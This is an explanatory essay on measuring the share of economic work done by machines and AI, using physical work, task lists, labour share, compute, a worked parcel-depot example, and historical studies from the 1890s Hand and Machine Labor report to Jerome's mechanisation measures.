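# Measuring how much of the economy's work machines and AI perform

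## What does it mean to say that machines do part of the economy's work?

Machines do part of nearly every kind of work. Engines lift and carry, software sends invoices, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write computer code and answer customers. Since the 1890s, statisticians, engineers and economists have tried to measure the share of work that machines do. Their estimates range from nearly all of the economy's work to a small share of it, and much of the difference comes from what they chose to count.

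Machines' share of the economy's work is the amount they do (the numerator) divided by the total amount (the denominator), with both counted in the same unit. A different choice of unit, numerator or denominator can change the share even if nobody in any workplace does anything differently.

Hours are perhaps the most obvious unit, but an AI's hours are hard to compare with a person's. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) compared employees' hours at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, with those of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. By August 2026 the hours of interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1, so by that measure AI did 86% of the work. But an hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's attention. Reading everything their agents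 wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so presumably much of it goes unread.

How much work counts as machine work depends on whether "machines" means all machines or only AI. A payroll program that follows fixed rules is a machine doing clerical work, but it isn't AI. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which rates nearly 19,000 tasks country by country, records the role of AI separately because conventional software, optimisation and robots account for many of the tasks open to automation.

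The denominator can be the work of one firm or a whole country, with or without unpaid work such as cooking at home. It can also grow. Anthropic's employees now spend time building tools that make AI agents' activity visible and monitoring that activity, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work." This adds new human work to the total while the agents take over old work.

### What people have counted

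Physical work, in the physicist's sense, is energy transferred by moving or lifting something. Its units are joules or kilowatt-hours (kWh). Lifting a 10-kilogram parcel by one metre takes about 98 joules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, enough for some 37,000 such lifts. Energy researchers often prefer a broader quantity, useful work, which also includes heat and light that serve their intended purpose. Physical work is well suited to comparing people with machines because a joule is the same whether it comes from a muscle or a motor, but it captures very little of most of what an accountant does.

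Economists therefore more often count tasks. A task is a unit of work activity, such as preparing an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an economic model of the United States in 2030, sorts the tasks in every job into those that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or creates. A nurse's job, for example, can survive even if the tasks in it change a great deal.

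The usual list of tasks comes from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and what each involves. According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, the list in release 30.2 has 18,796 rows, some labeled "supplemental" because they rate low on relevance or importance to the occupation. The ratings come largely from people who do the jobs and from occupational experts. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports such data for 912 occupations.

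A task share is the fraction of tasks on a list that machines do, and it depends on how the list divides the work and how much each task counts. A plain count gives something a nurse does once a month the same weight as something she does all day. To avoid that, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, weight each task by an estimate of the working time it takes, derived from survey answers about relevance and frequency. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, use workers' ratings of importance instead. Both choices are sensible, but they can give different results, because a task that takes a nurse seconds, such as checking a dose, may matter more than an hour of paperwork.

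The economy's work can also be measured in income. The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines it as labour compensation in a sector divided by the current-dollar value of that sector's output. The official US share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In early 2000 it was 63.9%, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Workers' share of gross domestic income, which is all the income that production in the country generates, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

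The other half, which workers don't receive, goes to business owners as profits, interest or rent, as Scheid (2026) points out. It isn't a measure of machines' work, because some of it, such as the rent on a plot of land, has nothing to do with how much work machines do.

The newest unit is compute, or computing power. People count it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in chips of a standard type. For language models, the AI systems that read and write text, they often count tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Tokens are easy to record but hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, conversations about better-paid work generally used more tokens, but with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about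 pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. Calculating machines' share of work in compute also requires someone to decide how many operations equal a person's day of work.

### Four statements about AI and a task

Even when people agree to measure work in tasks, "AI does 30% of an accountant's work" can mean that AI could do 30% of the tasks, that someone uses AI for them, that AI does them alone, or that AI decides how to do them. People often confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

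Claims about what AI could do are claims about exposure. Mouchel and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a current AI system could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. An accounting task can therefore count as exposed even if no accountant has ever used AI for it. AI also doesn't have to complete the task alone, so the task counts if an accountant still does it but could work twice as fast with AI.

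Adoption means using AI for a task, and measures of it depend heavily on the unit of observation. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, found estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9% to 78%. A survey of firms counts a company once, whether one clerk uses AI weekly or the entire staff uses it all day. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the US Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from whether firms used AI "in the production of goods and services" to whether they used it in "any business function", the figure rose from 10% to 17%. Records of actual use avoid the wording problem, but Lee and colleagues observe that the same log entry could come from someone who relies on AI for the task or someone who was just trying it out.

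The claim that AI does a task alone is stronger, and direct evidence for it is harder to find. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where a person hands over a task with little or no input, and augmentation, where the two work through it together. The automation category comes closer to measuring what AI does alone, but it is still loose because it includes exchanges in which the person asks for an email and then for a more casual version. Anthropic also asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. This question is again about ability, so users could count tasks they still do by hand every morning.

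Lee and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in instruction files that people write to set up AI agents for recurring work and then publish on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Someone who writes out a goal and a procedure for an agent has gone further toward handing over work than someone who types a question. The researchers call this delegated exposure and place it innermost of four nested layers: what AI can do, what available tools make usable, what workers use, and what they commit to AI. The files are good evidence of intent, but they don't show how often the agents then ran or whether anyone redid their work.

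Doing a task is separate from deciding how to do it. AI can do a whole task and decide very little. When Anthropic rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how much they left to Claude's judgment, translations scored near the bottom, since the original text largely determines the answer, while websites and apps scored near the top. A machine can also decide how a task is done without doing it, as when a van driver follows a route chosen by a computer.

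"Deciding" also covers more than one kind of choice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software for a user. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do, and what counts as finished) from execution (which files to change, what code to write), and credited each decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. So in these sessions, people mostly decided what the work should be and AI mostly decided how to do it. These figures average unweighted shares, so choosing a file name could count as much as choosing a product.

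### A parcel depot

An imaginary parcel depot shows how several of these measures apply to the same workplace. It has 20 workers, who each do 0.6 kWh of muscle work a day, or 12 kWh in total. Conveyor belts, lifts and vans do another 1,188 kWh. Machines therefore do 99% of the depot's 1,200 kWh of physical work.

Machines do four of the depot's ten kinds of task: moving parcels along the belt, sorting them by barcode, weighing them, and paying small refunds. Their task share is therefore 40%. The gap between 99% and 40% comes largely from jobs like driving, where the engine supplies nearly all the energy but a person performs the task. The machines' share of costs is lower still, at 33%, because the depot spends $6,000 a day, $4,000 on wages ($200 per worker) and $2,000 on machines.

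The depot also makes 100 decisions a day: 30 about small refunds, 50 about routes, and 20 about staffing and contracts. Software with fixed rules settles the refunds and people settle the rest, so software's share of the decisions is 30%.

Now the depot replaces its one dispatcher with an AI system that costs $10 a day and chooses all 50 routes.

| Measure of the machines' share | Before | After |
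|---|---|---|
| Physical work | 99% | 99% |
| Kinds of task | 40% | 50% |
| Daily costs | 33% | 35% |
| Decisions, by number | 30% | 80% |
| Decisions, by money at stake | 0.5% | 5.7% |

The physical share stays the same, because the dispatcher lifted almost nothing compared with the belts and vans, and choosing a route doesn't move any parcels. The task share rises by one task in ten.

That last result depends on how many tasks are on the list. If dispatching had been split into choosing routes, assigning drivers and warning customers about delays, there would be twelve kinds of task, and the same change at the same depot would raise the machines' share from 33% to 58%. If the depot asked somebody to check the AI's routes each morning, that would add an eleventh task to the original list, done by a human, and the share after the change would be 45% instead of 50%.

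The cost share hardly rises because the AI is cheap. Machines now cost $2,010 out of $5,810, or 35%. If the AI had cost $200 a day, as the dispatcher did, the share would have been 37%, so a cheaper machine adds less to the cost share for the same work. The $190 that the depot saves is no longer part of the costs. If the owner keeps it as profit, it lowers the labour share, although it isn't a payment for a machine's work.

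Software's share of decisions rises from 30% to 80%, but this measure counts a $10 refund the same as a long-term contract. Suppose the daily totals at stake are $300 for refunds, $3,000 for routes, $5,000 for staffing and $50,000 for contracts. Measured by money at stake, software's share rises from 0.5% ($300 of $58,300) to 5.7% ($3,300) when it takes over the routes. People still control nearly all the money, mainly because they still sign the contracts.

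Both figures are correct, but which one changed more depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The share by number rose by 50 percentage points and nearly tripled, while the share by money rose by only about 5 points but grew elevenfold.

For simplicity, the example assumes that the software's choice is final. If a supervisor reviewed every route and could change it, we would first need a test of who had really decided. The result also depends on weighting decisions by money. A manager who instead weighted them by the number of customers they affect each day might well rank routing first, since every parcel travels on some route. By that measure, the AI would have taken over most of the depot's decisions.

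## How much of the physical work do machines do?

In rich countries, machines do nearly all of the physical work, probably more than 98%. Researchers calculate such figures by taking the energy that goes into an economy, estimating how much of it ends up moving, heating or lighting something, and dividing the result among people, animals and machines.

### From fuel to useful work

The exergy of an energy source such as coal, diesel or hay is the most physical work that anyone could in principle get out of it. Exergy can differ greatly from energy. *Accounting for growth* (Ayres and Warr, 2005) gives the example of the ocean, which holds an enormous amount of heat that can do virtually no work, because a heat engine needs a difference in temperature to run. For ordinary fuels, though, the two are close. A kilogram of diesel has about 42 megajoules of exergy, or 11.7 kWh.

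Conversion efficiency is the fraction of exergy that becomes useful work. If a lorry turns 20% of the diesel's exergy into motion against the air and the road, the kilogram yields about 2.3 kWh of useful work, and the rest is lost, mostly as heat. Ayres and Warr put the efficiency of horses and mules at about 4%, so a horse needs about 25 units of exergy in feed for each unit of work.

Heat is harder to count than motion. In *Fossil-Fueled Civilization* (2017), the energy historian Vaclav Smil mentions that his home furnace is rated at 97% because nearly all of the gas's energy ends up in the house. But the gas could have driven a turbine, whereas air at room temperature can do hardly any work, so the furnace is very inefficient in terms of exergy, the capacity to do work. This is one reason published efficiencies differ so much. Smil puts the world average at about 50% in 2015, while Ayres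 and Warr's estimates for the United States stay below 40% for every type of use up to 1998.

### A day's labour in kilowatt-hours

A person can sustain 50 to 100 watts of physical effort, and Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world* takes 75 watts as a reasonable average. Over an eight-hour day, that is 0.6 kWh, the same as each worker's output in the parcel depot. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, found that people's capacity for heavy work changed little between antiquity and the start of industrialisation.

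By Smil's figures, Americans used about 13,000 kWh of electricity each in 2010, or 36 kWh a day. Even if every American did eight hours of heavy labour every day, muscles would supply only 0.6 kWh of the combined daily total of 36.2 kWh, or 1.7%. The real share must be far smaller, because most people do no heavy labour. Some of the electricity makes heat and light rather than motion, but this total also leaves out the engines of every car, lorry and aircraft in the country.

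### From horses to engines

The share was much lower in the nineteenth century. *Exergy, Power and Work in the US Economy, 1900-1998* (Ayres, Ayres and Warr, 2002) reprints estimates of the mechanical work done in the United States from 1850, originally from books by Dewhurst (1955) and by Schurr and Netschert (1960). The estimates are in billions of horsepower-hours, and one horsepower-hour is about 0.75 kWh. "Machines" here means all inanimate sources, including waterwheels and windmills as well as engines.

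| Year | Animals | Machines | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 40% |
| 1860 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 44% |
| 1870 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 50% |
| 1880 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 59% |
| 1890 | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68% |
| 1900 | 16.9 | 57.6 | 77% |
| 1910 | 18.0 | 142.8 | 89% |
| 1920 | 15.2 | 268.1 | 95% |

Animals did more work each decade than the last until 1910, so for sixty years machines increased their share by adding new work. Horses' work began to shrink only after that.

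The estimates leave out work done by people, but we can add a rough figure for it. *Energy Transitions in U.S. History, 1800–2019* (Suits, Matteson and Moyer, 2020) puts human food at less than 5% of US energy use in the early nineteenth century, and feed for draft animals at about three times as much. People and draft animals turn food into work with similar efficiency, so people did perhaps a third as much physical work as animals. If that ratio still held in 1850, people would add 1.8 billion horsepower-hours to the table's first row. Animals would then have done half of the work, machines a third and people a sixth. The figure for people is probably too high, because Suits and colleagues counted 3,000 kilocalories a day for everyone, including children.

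By 1900 human muscle supplied very little of the physical work done in the United States. Ayres and Warr estimated that at most 12.5 million American men did heavy manual work, each with no more than 1,500 kilocalories a day to spare for it. They converted the total into 0.16 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), but the correct figure is about 0.03. At the 15% efficiency they assume for muscles, these men did about 1.5 billion horsepower-hours of work, or 2% of the national total. Correcting the error strengthens their argument that they could safely ignore human muscle. They also left women out because, they said, women's work did not contribute to GDP at the time. That is a poor reason to exclude it from a count of joules, but even doubling the figure to include women would bring it only to 4%.

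According to an estimate from the first half of the twentieth century, human labour did about one-eighth of the world's work and coal did two-thirds. Water power did less than people and much less than petroleum. The amount of work done per person varied greatly between countries. It was 13 horsepower-hours a day (almost 10 kWh) in the United States, but less than half a horsepower-hour (0.37 kWh) in India and China. That is less than one labourer's daily output, so muscles presumably still did much of the work there.

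Even before industrialisation, people's share of the physical work was a bad guide to how much the economy needed them. Farms show this most clearly. According to Suits and colleagues, draft animals on American farms in the early nineteenth century ate about eight times as much as all the human labourers, including enslaved children. People therefore did only about a ninth of the muscle work in the fields. Yet a cotton crop was worthless without people to pick it, and nobody had a workable mechanical picker until the 1920s. Suits and colleagues conclude that labourers were valuable for their dexterity and reasoning, and that their power was relatively unimportant.

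Animals and machines made farm workers far more productive. Tilling a hectare by hand takes a strong man about 400 hours, according to Visualizing Energy, and with a pair of oxen it takes about 65. According to Smil, a farmer on the Great Plains in 1900 controlled at most 5 kilowatts with six large horses, and a century later his great-grandson's tractor delivered more than 250. Yet the energy going into American fields fell by more than half per head of population when tractors replaced horses, largely because horses have to eat even when they aren't working, while idle tractors burn no fuel. So the energy a farm takes in can fall while machines' share of its work rises towards 100%.

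### Energy slaves

In 1940 the American designer Buckminster Fuller created a unit for comparing machines with labourers, the "energy slave." In the version that PBS's *Energy Consumption* describes, one energy slave does the work of a hard-working man, or 150,000 foot-pounds a day for 250 days a year. By this count the average American had more than 8,000 energy slaves at the end of the twentieth century.

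The number depends heavily on how much work a man is assumed to do. In metric units, 150,000 foot-pounds is only 0.056 kWh, or an average of 7 watts over eight hours. A labourer working at 75 watts produces 0.6 kWh in that time, about ten times as much.

The answer also depends on what counts as work. Over a year, 8,000 energy slaves would do about 113,000 kWh of work. According to the same PBS account, Americans' total energy use was 351 million British thermal units per person in 1973, or about 103,000 kWh, and barely changed afterwards. So the figure of 8,000 is apparently based on counting all the energy in fuel as work, including the large part lost as waste heat. If we keep this generous count but assume each labourer does 0.6 kWh a day, the average American has about 690 of them. If we count only electricity, the number is 87.

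Skerrett wrote in *Country's Motive Energy* that the work done in the United States each year would have required 3 billion hard-working slaves. Time magazine equated a billion horsepower of American industrial equipment with ten billion men, or about 75 watts per man. That is a reasonable figure for a labourer, but horsepower measures a machine's maximum power, so the total includes the full capacity of a pump that stands idle for most of the year.

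All these conversions assume that a joule from a machine replaces a joule from a man. Fuller noted that energy slaves can work at 5,000°F, without sleep, and to tolerances of a ten-thousandth of an inch. No number of labourers could melt steel with their muscles. The 8,000 figure therefore illustrates a quantity of energy, not the number of people needed to replace the machines.

### Useful work and economic growth

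Ayres and Warr wanted to know whether useful work could explain the growth of the American economy. In the 1950s economists had found that growth in labour and capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) accounted for only part of the growth in output. Robert Solow attributed the rest, which became known as the Solow residual, to technical progress, but nobody had a good independent measure of it.

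Ayres and Warr built their series for 1900 to 1998 by first adding up the exergy of the economy's inputs, including fuels, wood, crops, animal feed and metal ores. They then divided the fuels into those used for heat, electricity, other engines, and purposes other than fuel. The records weren't always detailed enough for this. Before 1917, for instance, published statistics did not separate the coal burned by railways from the coal burned by stationary steam engines, so Ayres and colleagues split it in proportion to the horsepower of each kind of engine. For each use, they multiplied the exergy by that year's efficiency, which they took from engineering literature. Electricity was easier because power stations already recorded their output in kilowatt-hours. They estimated animals' work as 4% of the exergy in their feed and counted human muscle work as zero.

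Ayres and Warr call the result "physical work", but it includes heat, so "useful work" is the more accurate term. It grew much faster than the fuel input because engines and power stations became more efficient. The fuel needed for a kilowatt-hour of electricity fell by a factor of ten over the century, while electricity consumption grew more than 1,300-fold.

They then put useful work into a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. The usual inputs are labour and capital, and useful work became the third. They adapted a formula by the physicist Reiner Kümmel:

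Y = A · U · exp[ a · L/U − b · (U + L)/K ]

Here Y is output (GDP), U is useful work, L is hours of labour and K is the stock of capital, with each input set to 1 in 1900. A is a constant, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. If all three inputs double, the ratios inside the brackets stay the same and output doubles. The formula also lets the importance of each input change over time. For example, a 1% increase in labour raises output by (a · L/U − b · L/K) per cent, which depends on how much useful work and capital there is per hour of labour. In the more common Cobb–Douglas function, that percentage is the same throughout the century.

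American GDP grew faster than labour, capital or raw energy. A formula that uses only these inputs, and in which doubling them all exactly doubles output, cannot explain that growth, because its output can never grow faster than all of its inputs. Useful work grew faster than GDP until about 1970, so including it in the formula removes this problem.

Using useful work, including work by animals, instead of fuel energy as the third input cut the mean squared error from 22.9 to 0.9. The typical error fell from nearly five times the size of the 1900 economy to about equal to it, over a period in which the economy grew roughly twentyfold. Leaving out horses and mules raised the mean squared error to 3.6, so animal work still mattered to the result. Until the mid-1970s, almost no residual remained except during wars and similar disruptions.

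After that the formula began to fall short, and by 1998 it left about 12% of the growth since 1975 unexplained. In an earlier working paper, *Accounting for Growth*, Ayres and Warr (2002) suspected that information technology was mainly responsible. Airline reservation systems, for example, filled more of the seats on each flight. By 2005 they gave equal prominence to the possibility that high oil prices had pushed firms to save energy. American vehicles went twice as far on a unit of fuel in 1989 as in 1970, mostly because they became lighter and more aerodynamic. A lighter car takes less work to carry the same passenger, so output can grow without more work. The calculation does not show how much of the 12% came from information technology and how much from energy savings.

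### Does useful work cause growth?

Many economists doubt that energy can matter this much, because it costs so little. Payments to the owners of fuels and other extracted resources are perhaps 3 or 4% of American GDP. In the standard theory, an input's share of costs determines how much it affects output, so at a share of 4%, doubling energy would raise output by less than 3%.

Ayres and Warr reply that the textbook proof of this rule assumes an economy that makes a single product from labour and capital alone, like a bakery that needs no flour or fuel. In a real economy, energy goes into materials, which go into parts, which go into finished goods, and each stage can multiply energy's effect. Most useful work also has no market price. A power company sells electricity, but a haulage firm doesn't buy the motion of its own lorries. Fix (2020), in *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources*,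 goes further, arguing that economists have confused income with production for centuries, because early political economists set out to justify the incomes of workers, landowners and capitalists. I think the reply shows that energy could matter more than its cost share suggests, but not how much more.

Ayres and Warr depend on the statistical fit for that, and a good fit is easy to get when every series rises for decades. They cite Hannon and Joyce (1981), who fitted American output from 1929 to 1969 with capital and energy and found that energy accounted for nearly all of the growth. When they used capital and electricity instead, capital accounted for nearly all of it. Capital and labour without any energy also fitted well. The three versions can't all be right, yet each explained more than 99% of the variation.

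Ayres and Warr later repeated their tests on year-to-year changes, which removes much of the shared upward trend, and reported essentially the same results, though without giving the figures in the paper. Raw energy also rose over the century and still fitted badly, which supports their case. But they chose useful work after seeing that raw energy failed, and their formula has two adjustable numbers, which give it some freedom to fit the data. The close fit is decent evidence that efficiency gains help explain growth, but much weaker evidence for the exact size of their effect.

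Even a real connection could run from growth to energy use, since richer people buy more cars and heat bigger houses. Ayres and Warr accept this and describe a loop in which cheaper energy makes goods cheaper, people buy more of them, and larger production makes energy cheaper again. Economists have tested the direction by checking whether past changes in energy use help predict growth, or the reverse. Ayres and Warr report that the results were ambiguous when researchers added up the heat in all fuels, but that energy use seemed to drive growth when researchers gave more weight to higher-quality fuels. These tests measured energy consumption rather than useful work, and a third factor could still drive both energy use and growth.

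### Why the share stopped being informative

Machines' share of useful work has almost no room left to rise. Excluding human work, their share in the United States rose from 40% to 95% between 1850 and 1920, reflecting an enormous change in how people farmed, travelled and manufactured. In the earlier comparison of 36 kWh of electricity with 0.6 kWh of muscle work, machines' share is 98.3%. If machines did twice as much work, their share would rise only to 99.2%, and if they did half as much, it would fall only to 96.7%.

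The share also doesn't capture changes in work that needs little energy, such as the depot replacing its dispatcher with an AI system. The total includes the electricity that AI systems use, but a kilowatt-hour counts the same whether the computer is drafting a contract or sitting idle. Horsepower per worker, which factory statisticians used, has no upper limit, unlike the share, but it also measures only power.

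The share also doesn't measure who controls the machines. The US Geological Survey (USGS) wrote that with steam and electric power, man became "the operator of machines instead of being the primary source of power." Since then, machines have taken over some of the operating. Smil notes that on Japan's high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, an automatic system applies the brakes if a train goes too fast. Stopping the train takes the same amount of energy whether the driver or the system decides to brake.

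## What did the first studies of mechanisation find that horsepower missed?

By 1900 machines did about three-quarters of the physical work in the United States. That figure doesn't show which steps in making a shoe had changed, or how much labour the change had saved. To find out, the US Department of Labor spent the second half of the 1890s timing each step in making the same product by hand and by machine.

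### The Hand and Machine Labor study

Congress ordered the study in 1894, while men who knew both the old methods and the new were still alive. The Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, sent agents to factories with the most modern machinery, and then to workshops that made the same products with simple hand tools. His report covers 672 precisely specified products, 626 of them manufactured goods, in almost 1,600 pages. For each product, the agents listed every operation in order, with the time it took, the workers who did it, their tools and any source of power. They also noted which factory operations did the job of which hand operations.

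Factories almost always made more than workshops, so the agents converted all the times to a common quantity. For example, one factory made a batch of 300 steel garden rakes, and the agents divided its times by 25 to get the time for a dozen. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) reports that a man with water-powered shears cut the iron for a dozen rakes in 2 minutes 24 seconds, while inspecting the rakes and overseeing the works, which required no tools, took ten times as long.

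The hand records are less reliable than the factory ones. For about three quarters of the products, agents found no workshop still using the old methods. They instead searched historical records or tracked down people who had once done the work, and one record dates from 1813.

The entry for men's laced shoes, discussed by Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, shows how much a factory could reorganise a craft. A shoemaker working alone went through 72 operations, while the factory had 173. Steam powered 80 of these (46%), including trimming the leather, nailing the heels and polishing. In the others, workers sorted leather by eye, cut out parts with knives, or looked after the steam engine.

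Some of the shoemaker's work disappeared from the factory. He carved a wooden last, the form around which he built the shoe, for each customer. That took 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for a hundred pairs. The factory bought standard lasts from a specialist supplier and used them for thousands of pairs of shoes, so each pair took very little of the supplier's labour.

Steam-powered machines rarely worked without an operator. For example, the operator of a powered trimming machine held the unfinished shoe upside down and turned it quickly against the blade, and a slip could ruin the upper. In today's terms, this use of steam power is closer to augmentation than to automation.

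### How much of the gain came from power?

Wright had hoped to calculate how much time machinery saved overall, but his staff couldn't combine so many different records. More than a century later, Atack and colleagues digitised the report and made the calculation. They dropped every product whose hand version used any water or steam power, which left 551 products and 4,405 operations that existed in both workshop and factory. They counted an operation as mechanised if the factory used steam or water power for any part of it.

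By that definition, factories had mechanised 55% of the matched operations. The figure falls to 47.5% if it includes operations that existed only in factories. Yet Atack and colleagues estimate that establishments that used power produced about 94% of manufacturing output, by value, in 1904. Their figure is higher because a factory with one steam engine counts as a powered establishment even if half its operations are still manual.

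On average, a matched operation took 17% as long in the factory as by hand. A whole product, including operations that appeared or disappeared, took 14% as long. The agents deliberately chose the most modern factories, so the sample overstates the change for manufacturing as a whole, but probably not by much. A gain of this size over the nineteenth century would require productivity growth of about 1.8% a year, and the actual rate was roughly 1.5%.

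A third of the operations in the factories were new, but they took up only 16% of the working time because many were brief. Some of the new workers ran the steam engines. A larger group supervised others or inspected the finished goods, which mattered more once no single craftsman was responsible for the result.

Atack and colleagues compared operations within the same product to find out how much of the gain came from power. Powered operations had sped up most, but unpowered ones had also become much faster. The estimates imply that an unpowered operation in a factory took about 30% of the time it took by hand, and a powered one about 11%. Averaged over all operations, power multiplied productivity by about 1.8 and everything else multiplied it by about 3.3, for a combined gain of nearly sixfold. Because the two factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, and on that scale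 power accounts for 32.5% of the gain.

This could be an overestimate, because owners presumably installed machinery where they expected the largest savings, and some of those operations might have sped up a great deal anyway. The researchers therefore needed something that made power more likely in an operation but didn't depend on the owner's judgment. They used the verb that described each hand operation. A team member who knew the history of technology received only a list of these verbs and marked the activities that could technically be mechanised by the end of the century. The marked activities included cutting, sewing and smoothing, but not making, overseeing or finishing.

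Operations with a mechanisable verb were 32 percentage points more likely to use power than other operations in the same product. Dividing their extra time savings by 0.32 gives an estimate of the effect of power itself. By this estimate, power cut the time by 53%, rather than the 65% found in the simpler comparison, and accounted for 23.5% of the gain. The margin of error is wide enough that the difference between 53% and 65% could be due to chance.

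The method also assumes that a mechanisable verb saves time only by making the use of power more likely. That is doubtful, because mechanisable jobs such as cutting and sewing are repetitive, so a specialist with hand tools can also become very fast at them. If specialisation did speed up the work, even 23.5% is too high.

### Division of labour

Apart from power, specialisation is the most important cause that the researchers could measure. Atack, Margo and Rhode report in *De-skilling* that the average worker in a hand workshop did 49% of the operations in making a product, while the average factory worker did 9%. In their study of production times, this difference and the finer splitting of the work accounted for about 16% of the gain, half as much as power. Large production runs and shorter working days each accounted for 2 or 3%.

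The age of the hand records, which were on average 27 years older than the factory ones, accounts for nearly 10% of the gain. This mostly reflects older workshops being slower, rather than an effect of age itself. About a third of the gain remains unexplained, and the researchers claim to have shown a causal effect for power but not for any of these additional factors.

Specialisation is also hard to separate from power. If a steam engine led an owner to build a factory big enough for workers to specialise, the calculation counts the resulting gain as an effect of specialisation. But Atack and colleagues point out that the division of labour was increasing well before most manufacturers had engines. They think better transport was crucial, because a factory that could sell to distant towns had enough business to give each worker a single job. Power's direct effect was probably less than half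 of the gain, but its total effect could have been larger.

Specialisation also changed who did the work. The researchers sorted the study's 1,703 job titles into skilled and less skilled occupations. Skilled workers did 44% of the matched operations when goods were made by hand, but only 13% in factories. In 36% of operations, work shifted towards less skilled workers, which historians call deskilling.

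Power explains about 16% of this shift. That falls to 8%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, once the calculation also includes the scale of production, the division of labour and a few other differences. Division of labour explains about 46%. Even in operations that used no power in the factory, the share done by skilled manual workers fell from 42% to 18%.

These figures describe people's occupations better than the skill each operation required. A shoemaker who worked alone counted as skilled in everything he did, including the easy parts. Splitting his job among ten people therefore appears as deskilling in the data even if every operation is as hard as before. Anyone with the title "machine hand" counted as semi-skilled, however much dexterity the work required. The fall from 44% to 13% is good evidence that factories needed fewer all-round craftsmen, but weaker evidence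 that individual operations became easier.

### Jerome's five measures

A survey that took five years was little use for tracking mechanisation from year to year. The usual substitute was horsepower per worker, which people had been able to calculate from the census of manufactures since 1869. In *Mechanization in Industry*, the economist Harry Jerome examined how well this measure worked. Jerome (1934) explains in the opening chapter, *Summary*, that the project began in the 1920s, when Congress had restricted immigration and people wondered whether machines could replace the missing labourers. By the time he published the book, people were more worried that machines had replaced too many workers.

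Jerome compared five measures:

- horsepower per worker
- the share of output made by machine
- the share of workers who operate machines or serve them
- labour's share of cost, for which he used wages as a percentage of the value that manufacturing added to its materials
- the value of equipment per worker

Horsepower per factory worker rose from 1.14 in 1869 to 4.86 in 1929, although the census changed its coverage during that period. *Measures of Change in Mechanization* (Jerome, 1934) warned that part of the later growth came from a change in what the census counted. A factory with its own steam engine reported the engine's capacity, while one that bought electricity reported the combined capacity of all its motors, which was usually higher because the motors didn't all run at once.

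Jerome estimated that 100 horsepower of motors did the work of a 72-horsepower engine. A factory that switched to purchased electricity could report 39% more horsepower while doing the same work. Applying his ratio to all manufacturing reduces the growth in horsepower per worker between 1919 and 1929 from 50% to about 40%.

The main problem with horsepower, which better statistics would not have solved, is that a machine can replace a great deal of labour without using more power. Jerome's best example is window glass. One type of machine drew molten glass up into a cylinder, and skilled workers called flatteners then turned it into a sheet. *A Piece of Glass*, an article in Harper's, describes a flattener opening out a warm cylinder and smoothing it with a wooden block. Another type of machine drew the glass up as a flat sheet, ready for cutting. It made the flatteners unnecessary and used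 little or no extra power.

Some labour-saving equipment even reduced the need for power. A new high-speed warper, a machine that prepares yarn for weaving, saved labour in cotton mills and probably used less power than the old one because it kept the yarn under less tension. Chutes and sloping roller conveyors replaced men carrying loads and could run on gravity alone.

Horsepower was just as misleading for comparing industries. In 1929 cotton mills had 5.28 horsepower per worker and ice factories had 33.47. Yet when Jerome's investigators visited 50 cotton mills in 1925, they found that 67% of the workers operated machines and another 19% served the machines, for example by oiling looms or replacing bobbins. Ice factories needed so much power for refrigeration, and other industries needed it because their materials were heavy.

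The smallest factories, with one to five wage earners, had more horsepower per wage earner than any other size group. Jerome (1934), in *Differences in Degree of Mechanization*, doubted that they were really the most mechanised. Their owners did much of the work but weren't counted as wage earners, which made the ratio too high. Many of these factories probably also had larger engines than they needed.

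### Output, workers and wages

The share of output made by machine is easier to interpret, but it can differ from the share of workers who use machines. Jerome imagined an industry in which 25% of the workers make 75% of the output with good machinery, while the rest use old hand methods. This industry is 75% mechanised by output but 25% by workers, because each machine worker makes nine times as much as each hand worker.

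The gap between the two measures can widen as machines improve. If 10 people instead of 25 could make those 75 units, the machine share of output would stay the same, but the share of workers on machines would fall from 25% to 12%. Jerome recognised that counting machine workers has this problem when a machine becomes so automatic that it needs almost no workers.

The output share has its own weakness, because it can differ between stages of the same work. In coal mining, official statistics counted 75% of American soft coal as "mined" by machine in 1929, up from 5% in 1891. But this referred only to undercutting, in which a machine cuts a slot beneath the coal so that it comes down more easily. Self-feeding machines loaded less than 4% of the coal, and in the few mines that Jerome's investigators inspected in 1925, only 14% of the workers operated or served machines. A single output share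 for mining would depend on how much weight each stage was given.

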